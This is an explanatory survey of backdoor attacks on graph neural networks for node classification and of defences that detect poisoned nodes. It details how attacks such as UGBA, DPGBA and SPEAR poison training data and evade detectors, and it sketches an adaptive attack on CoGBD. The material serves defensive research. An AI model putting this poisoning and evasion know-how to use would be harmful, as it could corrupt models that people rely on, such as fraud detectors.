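# Defending graph neural networks against backdoor attacks: finding poisoned nodes and training robust models

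## How a backdoor gets into a graph neural network, and what a defence must do

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data whose items are linked, such as papers that cite one another, accounts that follow one another or customers who pay one another. The items are the nodes of a graph and the links are its edges. In node classification, some nodes come with labels, such as a paper's field of research or whether an account is fake, and the model predicts the labels of the others, often including nodes added after training.

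An attacker plants a backdoor in a graph neural network through its training data. The attacker attaches a small pattern, the trigger, to a few training nodes, the victims, and makes sure they carry the attacker's chosen label, the target class. A model trained on that graph puts most nodes that carry the trigger into the target class. It still classifies ordinary nodes about as well as before, so its accuracy on them doesn't reveal the attack. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang and Dai, 2024) gives the example of a transaction network, where someone who plants a trigger in a fraud detector's training data can later use the same trigger to disguise illegal transfers.

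### Message passing and the pull of one neighbour

A graph with $N$ nodes comes with a feature matrix $X$, whose row $x_i$ describes node $v_i$ in numbers, and an adjacency matrix $A$, in which $A_{ij}=1$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and $0$ otherwise. GNNs generally work by message passing. Each layer recomputes the representation of every node from that node's previous representation and those of its neighbours. Yu, Ma and colleagues, in *DShield*, write one layer as

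$$h_i^{(l+1)}=\sigma\big(\rho(h_i^{(l)},\{h_j^{(l)}: v_j\in\mathcal N(v_i)\})\,W^{(l)}\big),$$

where $\mathcal N(v_i)$ is the set of neighbours, $\rho$ combines their representations, $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. The starting representation is the feature vector itself. After two layers a node's representation depends on everything within two steps of it in the graph. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss over the labelled nodes, that is, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each node's recorded label.

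Most of the experiments on backdoors use the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Thomas Kipf and Max Welling. Its layer, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, give it, is

$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\big(\tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\,\tilde D^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\big).$$

The identity matrix $I$ links every node to itself, so that the sum includes the node's own features, and the diagonal matrix $\tilde D$ holds the number of links of each node, including the self-link. For node $i$, the formula sums the features of the node and its neighbours, giving each node $j$ in the sum the weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i\tilde d_j}$. If all nodes have the same number of links, this is a plain average.

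Averaging over neighbours helps because real graphs tend to show homophily, meaning that connected nodes usually have similar features or the same label. A paper on databases mostly cites other papers on databases, so the average over its neighbourhood is a less noisy guide to its field than its own words. But an attacker who can add a neighbour to a node can use the same averaging to influence how the model classifies that node.

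Suppose each node has one feature, where negative values indicate class A and positive values class B. A node has the value −1, and its three neighbours have −1.2, −1.0 and −0.8. The average of the four is −1.0, which puts the node in class A. An attacker then links it to a fourth neighbour with the value +6. The sum becomes +2 and the average over five nodes becomes +0.4, which moves the node into class B even though its own feature hasn't changed.

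The GCN weights make this worse. Suppose each ordinary neighbour has three links and the new node has only one. The new node then has weight $1/\sqrt{5\cdot 2}\approx 0.32$, against about 0.22 for each ordinary neighbour, and the result is roughly +1.0. The new node now needs a value of only about 2.8 to flip the node it is linked to, instead of more than 4 under plain averaging.

A value of +6 among neighbours near −1 would be easy to spot, but an attacker who poisons the training data can use a subtler trigger. Suppose nodes have a second feature, which is zero on almost every ordinary node, and the model scores a node by $x_1+w\,x_2$. On clean data the second feature is unrelated to class, so we set $w=0$. On a poisoned graph, where several nodes labelled B all have a neighbour with $x_2=1$, training can push $w$ up to, for example, 6. A trigger node with the values $(-1, 1)$ then moves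 the victim's average to $(-1, 0.2)$ and its score to $-1+6\cdot 0.2=+0.2$. Ordinary nodes have $x_2=0$ and keep their old scores. The example leaves out hidden layers and hundreds of further features, but it shows two reasons why backdoors are hard to notice. The trigger node resembles its surroundings, and accuracy on clean nodes does not fall.

### The attack from start to finish

The attacker begins by choosing victims among the training nodes. In the attacks of Zhang and Dai and several others these are unlabelled nodes, for which the attacker also supplies the label. Next the attacker attaches a trigger to each victim. A subgraph trigger consists of new nodes, usually no more than three, joined to the victim and to each other; a feature trigger alters some of the victim's own feature values and leaves the edges alone. Victims and trigger nodes together make up the poisoned nodes. (Many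 papers reserve that name for the victims, or call the victims target nodes.)

In a dirty-label attack, the victim nodes belong to other classes and the attacker labels them as the target class. In a clean-label attack, as Yu and colleagues define it, the victims already belong to the target class, so no label is wrong. When the defender trains a model, it learns to associate the trigger with the target class because this lowers the training loss. Once the model is in use, the attacker attaches a trigger to any new node they want it to classify as the target class.

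How practical this is depends on who can change the graph. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of social networks, where many labels of malicious users come from other users' reports and an attacker can easily link a few fake accounts to another user. Editing the features of existing nodes can be much harder. In a financial network, it might mean tampering with credit records. *SPEAR* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that an attacker will only ever control a few features.

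Attackers also want few victims, since each one adds to the risk of discovery. Dai and colleagues measured how the number of victims affects an attack's success on a citation graph of 169,343 papers. With 80 victims, an attack with generated triggers moved 37.4% of the test nodes carrying a trigger into the target class, and it needed 2,400 victims to reach 94.8%. Two attacks with handcrafted triggers had almost no success with 80. An attack needs far fewer victims when it chooses them carefully instead of at random. Dai and colleagues' own attack, which does this, reached 96.59% on the same graph with 160 victims, less than 0.1% of the nodes.

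### The attacks that serve as tests

A handful of attacks recur in nearly every evaluation. For each one, a defender mainly needs to know how its trigger compares with ordinary data.

SBA, the oldest of these attacks, uses random subgraphs as triggers. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* to target models that classify whole graphs, where the attacker rewires some existing nodes into a random pattern. Later work on node classification attaches the random pattern to the victim as new nodes. The trigger is not fitted to the victim, and the attack is often weak.

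GTA generates a separate trigger for each victim. *Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) first described it for an attacker who tampers with a pre-trained model that other people download and fine-tune. The benchmarks discussed below reuse its trigger generator to poison training data. In that use, the generator produces odd-looking features because it has no constraint against them.

UGBA, the attack of Dai and colleagues, trains its generator to give trigger nodes a high cosine similarity to the victim node they are attached to. Cosine similarity compares the direction of two feature vectors but ignores their length, and Zhang and Dai noticed that UGBA's trigger nodes have unusually large feature values, like the +6 in the example. Their own attack, DPGBA, avoids this by generating in-distribution triggers. It trains a second network to distinguish trigger nodes from typical clean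 nodes, and trains the generator to produce trigger nodes that this network misclassifies, until they statistically resemble clean ones.

SPEAR, from Ding and colleagues, changes a limited number of the victim's own features and adds no nodes or edges. It picks the features for their influence on predictions across the graph. In the two-feature example, it would set $x_2$ on the victim itself. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (May 2026) classes GTA, UGBA and DPGBA as subgraph attacks and SPEAR as a feature attack, and is one of the few papers to test both kinds.

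Clean-label attacks are another group. Yu and colleagues describe two, GCBA and PerCBA, which alter the features of victim nodes that already belong to the target class. Most dirty-label detectors rely on a mismatch between a node's label and its other properties, which these attacks remove.

The same attack can have very different success rates in different studies. Zhang and Dai measured a success rate of zero for SBA on the Flickr graph. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, measured 90.02% on the same graph, with the same number of victims and triggers of the same size. The way a trigger is attached to its victim can also vary within one attack. In Yang and colleagues' runs, DPGBA used a single edge on the small graph Cora, but on the large citation graph it joined all three trigger nodes to the victim, so cutting one edge would not disconnect the trigger.

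### What the defender has, lacks and wants

In the usual threat model, the attacker has the training data but not the architecture or weights of the defender's model. The attacker therefore designs triggers against a stand-in model, in most papers a two-layer GCN, and relies on them to work on other models too. The triggers generally transfer. Dai and colleagues averaged UGBA's success rate over three architectures and found that it exceeded 90% on all four of their graphs.

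The defender has the whole poisoned graph, including its features, edges and recorded labels, and may train any number of models on it. The defender does not know which nodes are victims, which class is the target, what form the trigger takes or whether there is a trigger at all. Yu and colleagues also assume the defender has no trusted set of clean validation nodes, because such sets are expensive to make. Without clean data, the defender cannot calibrate a detector's threshold and has no reference accuracy for detecting a drop.

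Zhang, Lin and colleagues state the goal as a minimisation over classifiers $f$. Let $V_{UC}$ be the clean nodes of a graph the model has not seen, $V_{UB}$ the nodes of that graph to which the attacker has attached triggers, $\tilde v_j$ such a node with its trigger, $y_t$ the target class and $\ell$ the cross-entropy loss:

$$\min_f\ \sum_{v_i\in V_{UC}}\ell(f(v_i),y_i)\;-\sum_{v_j\in V_{UB}}\ell(f(\tilde v_j),y_t).$$

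The left sum rewards correct labels on clean nodes. The right sum, with its minus sign, rewards low confidence in the target class wherever there is a trigger. This objective describes the aim, but a defender cannot minimise it as written. The defender knows neither $V_{UB}$ nor $y_t$, so every practical method has to guess them, normally using the nodes a detector has flagged and the label most of them share. The right sum also has no lower limit. As the confidence in the target class on a single node approaches zero, that node's term goes to minus infinity and could outweigh any number of mistakes on clean nodes. Yang and colleagues replace the negative loss with a separate penalty for predicting the target class, but do not specify its form.

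Neither version of the goal requires the model to predict the true class of a node with a trigger. A model that assigns every such node to a third class, neither the attacker's target nor the true class, fully meets the goal. The distinction between avoiding the target and predicting the true class matters with forty classes, but not for a fraud detector with two, where any node not classified as "honest" is classified as "fraud". The standard measurements do not capture this distinction.

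### Measuring a defence

Nearly all the papers follow a protocol that Dai and colleagues set out in 2023. They remove a random 20% of the nodes from the graph for testing. The attacker poisons the graph formed by the remaining 80%, where only a small share of the nodes have labels, and the defender trains on the result. This setting is called inductive because the test nodes are absent during training, like users who join a network later. After training, half of the test nodes receive triggers and the other half stay clean.

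The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of nodes in the half with triggers that the model puts in the target class. Yang and colleagues count only nodes whose true class is not the target. Without that filter, even a perfect model would have an ASR equal to the target class's share of the nodes. A model guessing at random among three classes would put a third of the nodes in the target class, which is about what Zhang and Dai measured for SBA on the three-class graph PubMed (33.8% and 34.4% for its two variants). The clean accuracy is the share of nodes in the half without triggers that the model classifies correctly.

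Methods that look for poisoned nodes are also judged on precision, the share of flagged nodes that really are poisoned, and recall, the share of poisoned nodes that the method flags. If a graph has 10 victims and a detector flags 12 nodes, 9 of them victims, its precision is 75% and its recall 90%. Some papers report these figures for victims alone, while Yang and colleagues report them separately for victims and trigger nodes. High precision is difficult because few nodes are poisoned. The large citation graph has 565 victims among about 135,000 training nodes, so a detector that caught every victim and wrongly flagged just 1% of the other nodes would have a precision below 30%.

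Most of the evidence comes from four graphs. Cora, PubMed and OGB-arxiv are citation networks, and Flickr links images that share properties. The accuracies in the table are from Zhang and Dai and are averages over three architectures trained without any attack.

| Graph | Nodes | Features | Classes | Clean accuracy, no attack | Usual number of victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 1,433 | 7 | 83.9% | 10 or 40 |
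| PubMed | 19,717 | 500 | 3 | 85.1% | 40 or 160 |
| Flickr | 89,250 | 500 | 7 | 46.0% | 80 or 160 |
| OGB-arxiv | 169,343 | 128 | 40 | 65.9% | 160 or 565 |

Published statistics for these graphs vary. Dai and colleagues list 1,443 features for Cora, while Yang and colleagues list 1,433, and edge counts can differ by a factor of two because some authors count each link twice, once in each direction. Nodes in Cora have about four neighbours on average, so the node in the worked example is fairly typical. Nodes in OGB-arxiv average nearly fourteen.

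The last two columns matter more for interpreting results. On Flickr, an undefended model misclassifies over half of the clean nodes, so a defence that preserves its accuracy still gets most of them wrong. On Cora, each half of the test set has only about 270 nodes, so a single node changes the result of one run by almost 0.4 percentage points. Most papers average five runs.

Papers also differ in how many victim nodes they poison. Zhang and Dai poison 10 on Cora and 40 on PubMed, as do Yang and colleagues, while Zhang, Lin and colleagues poison four times as many, 40 and 160. Poisoning more nodes strengthens the attack but also gives a detector more to find, so this choice alone can make a defence look better or worse. Some defences filter out suspicious nodes before training, and papers differ on whether they run the filter again on the test graph. Zhang and Dai apply theirs at both stages.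 Yang and colleagues, who compare several defences, apply the filters only during training, which leaves the triggers on the test nodes in place.

Clean accuracy alone is a poor way to detect a backdoor. In Zhang and Dai's experiments on Cora, it was 83.9% without an attack and between 83.2% and 83.6% with one. Yang and colleagues found larger drops in some cases; on the same graph, the GTA attack lowered it from 83.56% to 75.85%. But a defender who has only the poisoned graph would have no clean baseline to compare with.

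### Why defences for images do not carry over

Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers. According to Yu and colleagues, it is feasible to borrow the defences from that work for classifying whole graphs, because each graph is a separate sample, as an image is. But node classification violates several of the assumptions behind those defences.

Defenders of image models have three advantages that defenders of graph models lack. Anyone can see that a photograph of a dog is wrongly labelled "cat", but a person cannot tell a node's true class from a row of 500 numbers and a list of neighbours, as Yang and colleagues point out. Pixels also sit on a grid, which a defence can search for a small recurring patch. Zhang, Jia and colleagues noted early on that graphs have no such coordinates. A trigger can be attached to any node, and it may be dense, sparse or a single point. Finally,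 image attackers must keep the altered picture close to the original, which limits the changes they can make. An attacker who invents new nodes has no original to imitate, so Zhang and Dai had to build a similar constraint into DPGBA.

The most awkward difference from image data is that nodes affect one another. Deleting a suspicious node changes its neighbours' averages and, through them, the representations of nodes two steps away, whereas deleting an image leaves the other images unchanged. A false alarm therefore does more harm than losing one training example. A victim with a wrong label also passes its altered representation to clean neighbours, which may then look suspicious themselves.

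Anti-backdoor learning, a method from the image field, relies on a network's loss falling much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during training, which lets the defender identify the poisoned images early. Yu and colleagues doubt that this holds on graphs, where nodes share information through their edges. In tests by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, the method still cut the ASR of GTA to between 11% and 20% on six graphs. Against DPGBA, it left an ASR of about 11% on Citeseer, another citation network, about 53% on OGB-arxiv and 86.72% on Cora. A defender who does not know which attack is present therefore cannot predict how well the method will work.

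## Screening features and neighbourhoods before training a classifier

The simplest detectors examine the poisoned graph before the defender trains a classifier on it. They compare feature vectors and need neither labels nor a backdoored model. The defender can then train any GNN on the remaining graph. Two of these detectors, Prune and outlier detection, come from papers written mainly to present attacks that defeat them.

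### Cutting edges between dissimilar nodes

Xi and colleagues made GTA fit each trigger to its host partly because a pattern shared by every victim is easy to detect. Fitting removes the repetition, but it doesn't make the trigger resemble the node it hangs on. Dai and colleagues noticed that GTA's edges therefore join nodes with dissimilar features, which clean edges in a homophilous graph seldom do. Their defence, Prune, computes the cosine similarity of the two end nodes of every edge,

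$$\cos(x_u,x_v)=\frac{x_u\cdot x_v}{\|x_u\|\,\|x_v\|},$$

and cuts the tenth of the edges that score lowest. The resulting cut-off depends heavily on the features. It is about 0.1 on Cora, where each feature marks the presence of a word and two papers share few words. On OGB-arxiv, where the features are averaged word embeddings that tend to point the same way, it is about 0.8.

Cutting the edge between trigger and victim leaves the victim with a wrong label, so a variant called Prune+LD ("label discarding") also drops the labels of both nodes joined by each cut edge.

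This was enough against the attacks of the time. With 2,400 victims on OGB-arxiv, GTA's ASR fell from 94.8% without a defence to 1.4% under Prune and 0.04% under Prune+LD. SBA's random triggers held up better, and one variant still had an ASR of 31.2% under Prune and 15.3% under Prune+LD. On the smaller citation graphs, with far fewer victims, GTA's ASR under Prune was 17.6% on Cora and 28.1% on PubMed. Some of these remaining successes may be test nodes that belong to the target class anyway.

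On graphs without any attack, Prune lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 79.7% on Cora, from 46.4% to 43.0% on Flickr and from 65.5% to 62.2% on OGB-arxiv, but did not lower it on PubMed. Dai and colleagues call the impact negligible, though a defender who screens every graph as a precaution can lose about three points of accuracy when nobody has attacked.

Discarding labels could in principle do much more harm. If the cut edges were spread at random, a node with four neighbours would have a $1-0.9^4\approx 34\%$ chance of touching at least one, and a node with fourteen neighbours a 77% chance, so OGB-arxiv would lose most of its labels. Prune and Prune+LD had the same accuracy on the clean OGB-arxiv graph, so the dissimilar edges presumably cluster on a minority of nodes.

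UGBA, the attack from the same paper, gets past both versions with one extra term in the loss that trains its trigger generator:

$$\mathcal L_c=\sum_{i}\ \sum_{(j,k)\in\mathcal E_i}\max\big(0,\;T-\cos(x_j,x_k)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal E_i$ contains the edge that attaches the trigger to node $i$ and all the edges inside the trigger. An edge adds to the loss only while its similarity is below the threshold $T$. To remain effective against Prune+LD, the attack needed a $T$ above 0.2 on PubMed and above 0.8 on OGB-arxiv, which are roughly the defender's cut-offs on those graphs. The attacker can estimate these cut-offs well enough from the average similarity of the graph's edges, which anyone with the training data can compute. With this loss term, UGBA kept an ASR above 90% against Prune on all four graphs.

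### Removing nodes that an autoencoder reconstructs badly

UGBA's extra term does not constrain the length of a trigger node's feature vector. A trigger node with the features (10, 20) has a cosine similarity of 1 to a victim with (1, 2), but it contributes ten times as much to the victim's average. Zhang and Dai exploited this in a defence they call outlier detection (OD).

OD uses DOMINANT, an existing anomaly detector for graphs. DOMINANT is an autoencoder, a network that compresses each node into a short vector and then reconstructs the node's features and edges from it. Trained on the whole poisoned graph, it learns to reconstruct patterns that are common there but does badly on rare ones. The defender ranks the nodes by reconstruction error, deletes the 3% with the highest error and trains the classifier on the rest. The defender then applies the same trained autoencoder and error threshold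 to the test graph.

Zhang and Dai found that OD cut the ASR of GTA and UGBA to zero on all four graphs. Clean accuracy under those attacks changed by at most 0.2 percentage points on Cora, PubMed and Flickr, so OD loses much less clean accuracy than Prune. OD had almost no effect on SBA. One variant of that attack draws its trigger features from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the real features, and OD lowered its ASR on Cora only from 45.3% to 44.1%. SBA is a weak attack, but the result showed that OD can miss triggers whose features resemble real ones.

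DPGBA makes its triggers look ordinary while keeping the attack strong. Its generator learns to fool a second network, which is shown clean nodes as examples. Real graphs contain natural outliers, and a generator that imitated those could fool the second network, but the defender's detector would flag the resulting triggers. Zhang and Dai therefore first run DOMINANT, a detector that defenders use, on the clean graph and show the second network only nodes with ordinary reconstruction errors.

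In-distribution triggers are harder for a model to memorise, which is a drawback for the attacker. To compensate, Zhang and Dai add another loss term, which rewards triggers that give all victims similar representations, close to those of clean nodes in the target class. The finished attack kept an ASR above 90% under OD on every graph. Against five other outlier detectors, its lowest ASR was 90.9%, on PubMed.

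Zhang, Lin and colleagues later ran both defences against all three attacks on six graphs. The table gives the ASR on two of them.

| Graph | Attack | No defence | Prune | OD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GTA | 98.98% | 17.63% | 0.04% |
| Cora | UGBA | 98.76% | 98.89% | 0.03% |
| Cora | DPGBA | 97.72% | 91.82% | 94.33% |
| OGB-arxiv | GTA | 75.34% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| OGB-arxiv | UGBA | 98.82% | 93.07% | 0.01% |
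| OGB-arxiv | DPGBA | 95.63% | 90.47% | 93.30% |

DPGBA's high scores under Prune may come from a strengthened version of the attack. Its basic design does not make a trigger node similar to its victim, so Zhang and Dai added UGBA's similarity term when they tested it against Prune. Their results, 91.8% on Cora and 90.4% on OGB-arxiv, nearly match those in the table, which suggests that the table uses the same version. By contrast, *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* reports an ASR of 0.16% for DPGBA under Prune on OGB-arxiv.

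Feature triggers are a separate problem for both methods. SPEAR adds no trigger edge for Prune to cut, and it makes so few edits that the victim node still looks fairly normal to OD's autoencoder. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* reports that SPEAR's ASR on Cora was 97.3% without a defence, 99.6% under Prune and 99.4% under OD. OD did somewhat better on OGB-arxiv, where SPEAR's ASR was 72.6%.

### Comparing a node with its whole neighbourhood

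A paper on computer vision is a perfectly ordinary node in a citation graph, but it looks out of place if everything it links to concerns databases. That kind of local mismatch is the basis of CoGBD (Consistency-guided Graph Backdoor Defense), the method that *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* proposes. It starts from a quantity called feature-based homophily,

$$\mathcal H(v)=\mathrm{sim}\big(x_v,\ \mathrm{AGGR}\{x_u: u\in\mathcal N(v)\}\big),$$

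the similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbours. Prune scores one edge at a time. Feature-based homophily gives one score per node, and it can change when an attacker adds neighbours and also when an attacker edits the node itself, so in principle it covers both kinds of trigger.

The table shows the average values on poisoned graphs, with cosine as the similarity.

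| Nodes | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.177 | 0.265 | 0.320 | 0.835 |
| Victims, GTA | 0.133 | 0.144 | 0.227 | 0.585 |
| Victims, UGBA | 0.125 | 0.194 | 0.265 | 0.710 |
| Victims, DPGBA | 0.142 | 0.178 | 0.272 | 0.525 |
| Victims, SPEAR | 0.121 | 0.089 | 0.310 | 0.085 |
| Trigger nodes, GTA | −0.117 | −0.046 | −0.106 | −0.101 |
| Trigger nodes, UGBA | 0.158 | 0.202 | 0.277 | 0.800 |
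| Trigger nodes, DPGBA | 0.069 | 0.004 | −0.103 | 0.091 |

Every poisoned group is below the clean average, and some are far below it. DPGBA's trigger nodes, which six outlier detectors failed to catch, stand out clearly here because their generator makes them typical of the graph as a whole without accounting for where they are placed. But two gaps are very narrow. UGBA's trigger nodes on OGB-arxiv average 0.800 against 0.835 for clean nodes, and SPEAR's victims on Flickr average 0.310 against 0.320. These averages come without any measure of spread, and if clean nodes vary as much as one would expect, a difference of 0.01 would be useless for picking out individual nodes.

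### What the theorem assumes

*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* also gives a theorem that the victims of any effective backdoor attack have lower expected feature-based homophily than clean nodes. The proof assumes a simplified GNN without non-linear functions, uses the inner product as the similarity, and combines the neighbours into their mean, $m_v$.

It first asks what a trigger must do to work. Let $w_c$ be the classifier's weight vector for class $c$, $p_{v,c}$ the probability it currently gives that class for node $v$, and $y_t$ the target class. For small changes, a trigger lowers the loss on the target class only if it shifts the node's representation by some $\Delta h_v$ with

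$$\langle g_v,\Delta h_v\rangle>0,\qquad g_v=w_{y_t}-\sum_c p_{v,c}\,w_c .$$

The vector $g_v$ points from the model's current prediction towards the target class, and the trigger's effect must be at least partly in that direction.

A feature trigger pushes by changing $x_v$. The proof splits the change into a part along $g_v$ and a remainder $r_v$ at right angles to it, so that $\Delta x_v=\lambda g_v+r_v$ with $\lambda>0$. The neighbours stay as they were, so the victim's homophily changes by

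$$\lambda\,\langle m_v,g_v\rangle+\langle m_v,r_v\rangle .$$

Homophily falls if the first term is negative and the second doesn't offset it. The proof assumes both. It treats the target-class direction as pointing away from the victim's neighbourhood on average, which is plausible when victims come from other classes. It also assumes that $\langle m_v,r_v\rangle$ is at most zero on average, on the grounds that the attacker has no reason to make it positive, but an attacker who knows about the detector does have a reason.

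The argument for subgraph triggers is weaker. These triggers leave $x_v$ unchanged and alter $m_v$ by adding neighbours. The proof assumes that this lowers $\langle x_v,m_v\rangle$ by some margin, which is what it needs to show. The final comparison with clean nodes also requires that the victims were no more homophilous than average before the attack, which may not hold because the attacker chooses them.

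A small example shows that the assumption can fail. Suppose a model averages a node with its neighbours and assigns class A if the second feature of the average is positive and class B if it is negative. The victim has features (1, 0) and three neighbours with features (0.8, 0.6), so the model assigns it to class A. The cosine similarity and inner product between the victim and its neighbours' mean are both 0.8. The attacker then connects three trigger nodes to the victim, each with features (1, −1), which changes the neighbours' mean to (0.9, −0.2). The average including the victim now has a negative second feature, so the victim moves to class B, but the cosine similarity has risen to 0.98 and the inner product to 0.9. If the trigger nodes also link to one another, each has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the mean of its own neighbours, so the attack succeeds without making any node look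 inconsistent with its neighbourhood.

For trigger nodes, the paper gives an informal argument instead of a theorem. A trigger node's neighbourhood mixes the victim with other trigger nodes, and according to the argument, UGBA's similarity term controls only the node's similarity to the victim. However, the loss that Dai and colleagues define also covers the edges inside the trigger. That would explain why UGBA's trigger nodes come so close to the clean average, but the argument then doesn't explain why they stay below it.

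The case for CoGBD therefore rests on its experiments.

### The detector and its three errors

CoGBD doesn't rank nodes by homophily directly. Like OD, it trains an autoencoder on the poisoned graph and looks for nodes with large errors, but it changes what the network has to rebuild. A two-layer GCN turns each node into a hidden vector. From this, one small decoder network produces an estimate $\hat x_i$ of the node's own features, and another produces an estimate $\hat m_i$ of its neighbours' combined features $m_i$. The error of node $i$ is

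$$e_i=\|x_i-\hat x_i\|^2+\alpha\,\|m_i-\hat m_i\|^2+\beta\,\|x_i-\hat m_i\|^2 .$$

The first term is large for nodes with unusual features, and the second is large for nodes with unusual surroundings. The third compares the node's actual features with the neighbourhood the network predicts for it, and is the closest counterpart to feature-based homophily. The training loss is the sum of these three terms over all nodes. Because most nodes are clean, the network mostly learns the patterns of clean nodes.

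The formula for the combined features multiplies the adjacency matrix by the feature matrix, which sums over a node's neighbours, but the discussion of running time describes a mean. The difference matters for reimplementing the method, since a sum would give well-connected nodes large errors simply because they have many neighbours.

CoGBD also requires less computation than DOMINANT on large graphs. DOMINANT rebuilds the full adjacency matrix, which has about 18 billion entries for the roughly 135,000 training nodes of OGB-arxiv. CoGBD does not rebuild edges, and its running time grows linearly with the number of nodes and edges.

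The defender sorts the nodes by $e_i$ and flags the top 3%. It treats flagged nodes without labels as suspected trigger nodes and removes all their edges. It treats those with labels as suspected victims and keeps them in the graph, but reduces their influence with a weighted training loss. The ASR figures for CoGBD reflect both the detector and the weighted loss.

The combination cut SPEAR's ASR from 97.3% to zero on Cora, from 100% to zero on Flickr, from 96.6% to zero on OGB-arxiv and from 92.8% to 7.3% on PubMed. Clean accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the undefended model's.

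### How many poisoned nodes it finds

On OGB-arxiv, CoGBD flagged every victim under GTA and SPEAR, 91.27% of them under UGBA and 85.92% under DPGBA. It found all the trigger nodes of GTA and UGBA and 69.27% of DPGBA's. These numbers vary too much between experiments to justify two decimal places. In other experiments in the same paper, also with 565 victims, three-node triggers and the 3% rule, recall was 77% and 80% for DPGBA's victims and ranged from 66% to 91% for UGBA's.

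The recall figures also don't follow the homophily gaps closely. CoGBD found all of SPEAR's victims on Flickr, although their gap was only 0.01. GTA's trigger nodes on the same graph have an average homophily of −0.106, against 0.320 for clean nodes, but CoGBD found only 33.33% of them. The same figure appears in four of the nine combinations of graph and subgraph attack outside OGB-arxiv. Since each trigger has three nodes, the detector may be finding the same one every time, perhaps the one joined to the victim. On Cora, the recalls under UGBA amount to about 117 poisoned nodes, but 3% of the training graph is only about 69 nodes, so the cut-off there must have been looser or counted differently.

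Trigger size also affects detection. With a single trigger node per victim, recall for GTA's victims on OGB-arxiv dropped to 35.83%, which *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* attributes to the weaker mismatch that a small trigger creates around its victim. DPGBA's trigger nodes, in contrast, were harder to find in larger triggers. CoGBD found all of them when each trigger had one node, 69.56% with three and 18.23% with five. A larger trigger surrounds each of its nodes with similar ones, which may hide them.

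In these experiments, finding most of the victims or most of the trigger nodes was enough to stop the attack, even when CoGBD missed many nodes in the other group. When the defender flagged only 1% of the nodes, recall for UGBA's victims was zero, but CoGBD still caught all the trigger nodes and the ASR was zero. With five-node DPGBA triggers, CoGBD missed most of the trigger nodes, but recall for victims was 93.76% and the ASR was 0.01%.

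An ablation on OGB-arxiv removes one term of the error at a time and gives the clearest evidence of which terms contribute to the defence. The figures are the ASR after the full defence.

| Version | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.00% | 2.88% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| Without the node's own features | 0.00% | 55.66% | 0.08% | 0.00% |
| Without the neighbourhood | 0.06% | 42.74% | 78.46% | 0.72% |
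| Without the homophily term | 23.00% | 54.16% | 79.31% | 0.00% |

UGBA succeeds if any term is removed. DPGBA, whose trigger nodes look ordinary in isolation, succeeds if either neighbourhood term is removed, but removing the term for the node's own features makes no difference. SPEAR, the feature attack that motivated the method, stays at or below a 1% success rate whichever term is removed. On this graph, the homophily term therefore helps mainly against subgraph triggers and is not what stops SPEAR.

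### Consistent triggers and graphs with little homophily

An attacker who knows about CoGBD could target it the way UGBA targeted Prune. In UGBA's extra loss term, the attacker would replace the similarity across each edge with the similarity between each poisoned node and the average of its neighbours. This term is differentiable, and the attacker has the data to compute it. In an attack modelled more closely on DPGBA, the attacker would train CoGBD's own autoencoder on the clean graph and penalise triggers that raise its error. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* acknowledges that the gap for trigger nodes may persist unless the generator also enforces consistency with the whole neighbourhood, but it tests no attack that does so.

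Disguising such an attack would probably make it less effective, as it did for DPGBA. The loss would be greatest for SPEAR, which can edit only about 2% of a node's features, with a minimum of five, so each edit used to restore the match with the neighbours leaves one fewer for the trigger. An attacker who uses subgraph triggers has more freedom, since the new nodes can have any features. Choosing victims that are unusually similar to their neighbours would help either kind of attacker without using any feature edits.

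Screening can go wrong on graphs with little natural homophily, even without an attack. In a network where fraudsters deal mainly with honest customers, many legitimate edges join unlike nodes. Prune would still cut a tenth of the edges, including some of the most informative. CoGBD's theorem also cannot be relied on in such graphs, because a victim's neighbours may already resemble the target class. Features that push the victim towards that class would then make it more like its neighbours.

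Published tests provide little evidence about this case. CoGBD did well on Flickr, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues count among the graphs where linked nodes often differ in class, but Flickr's feature-based homophily is higher than Cora's. They tested their own detector on three more extreme graphs, Wisconsin, Cornell and Texas, but *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* gives no results for those graphs.

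If nodes differ from their neighbours in a regular way, the autoencoder might learn the pattern to some extent, which would keep the first two terms of the error small for clean nodes. But the third term is large whenever a node differs from its expected neighbourhood, even if the difference is predictable. The defender could shrink this term by lowering $\beta$, but has little basis for choosing $\beta$ without known poisoned nodes. On OGB-arxiv, removing the term altogether let DPGBA's ASR rise back to 79%.

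## Dropping edges at random to find victim nodes

Prune, OD and CoGBD all look for data that seem out of place. RIGBD (Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense), by Zhang and colleagues, instead looks for predictions that change sharply when a node loses some of its edges. The defender deliberately trains a backdoored model, removes edges, and records which labelled nodes' predictions change most. This test does not depend on the trigger's appearance, so a trigger that reaches the victim through an edge cannot evade it by being in-distribution.

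### Why the trigger's edge stands out

A backdoored model classifies a victim normally once the trigger is gone, so cutting the edge between the two should change the prediction.

In the two-feature example from the first section, where a node's score is the average of $x_1+6x_2$ over the node and its neighbours, the trigger node raises the victim's score from −1.0 (class A) to +0.2 (class B). Cutting the edge between the trigger and the victim returns the score to −1.0 and the victim to class A. If the defender instead cuts the edge to the ordinary neighbour with the value −1.2, the score rises to +0.55 and the victim stays in class B.

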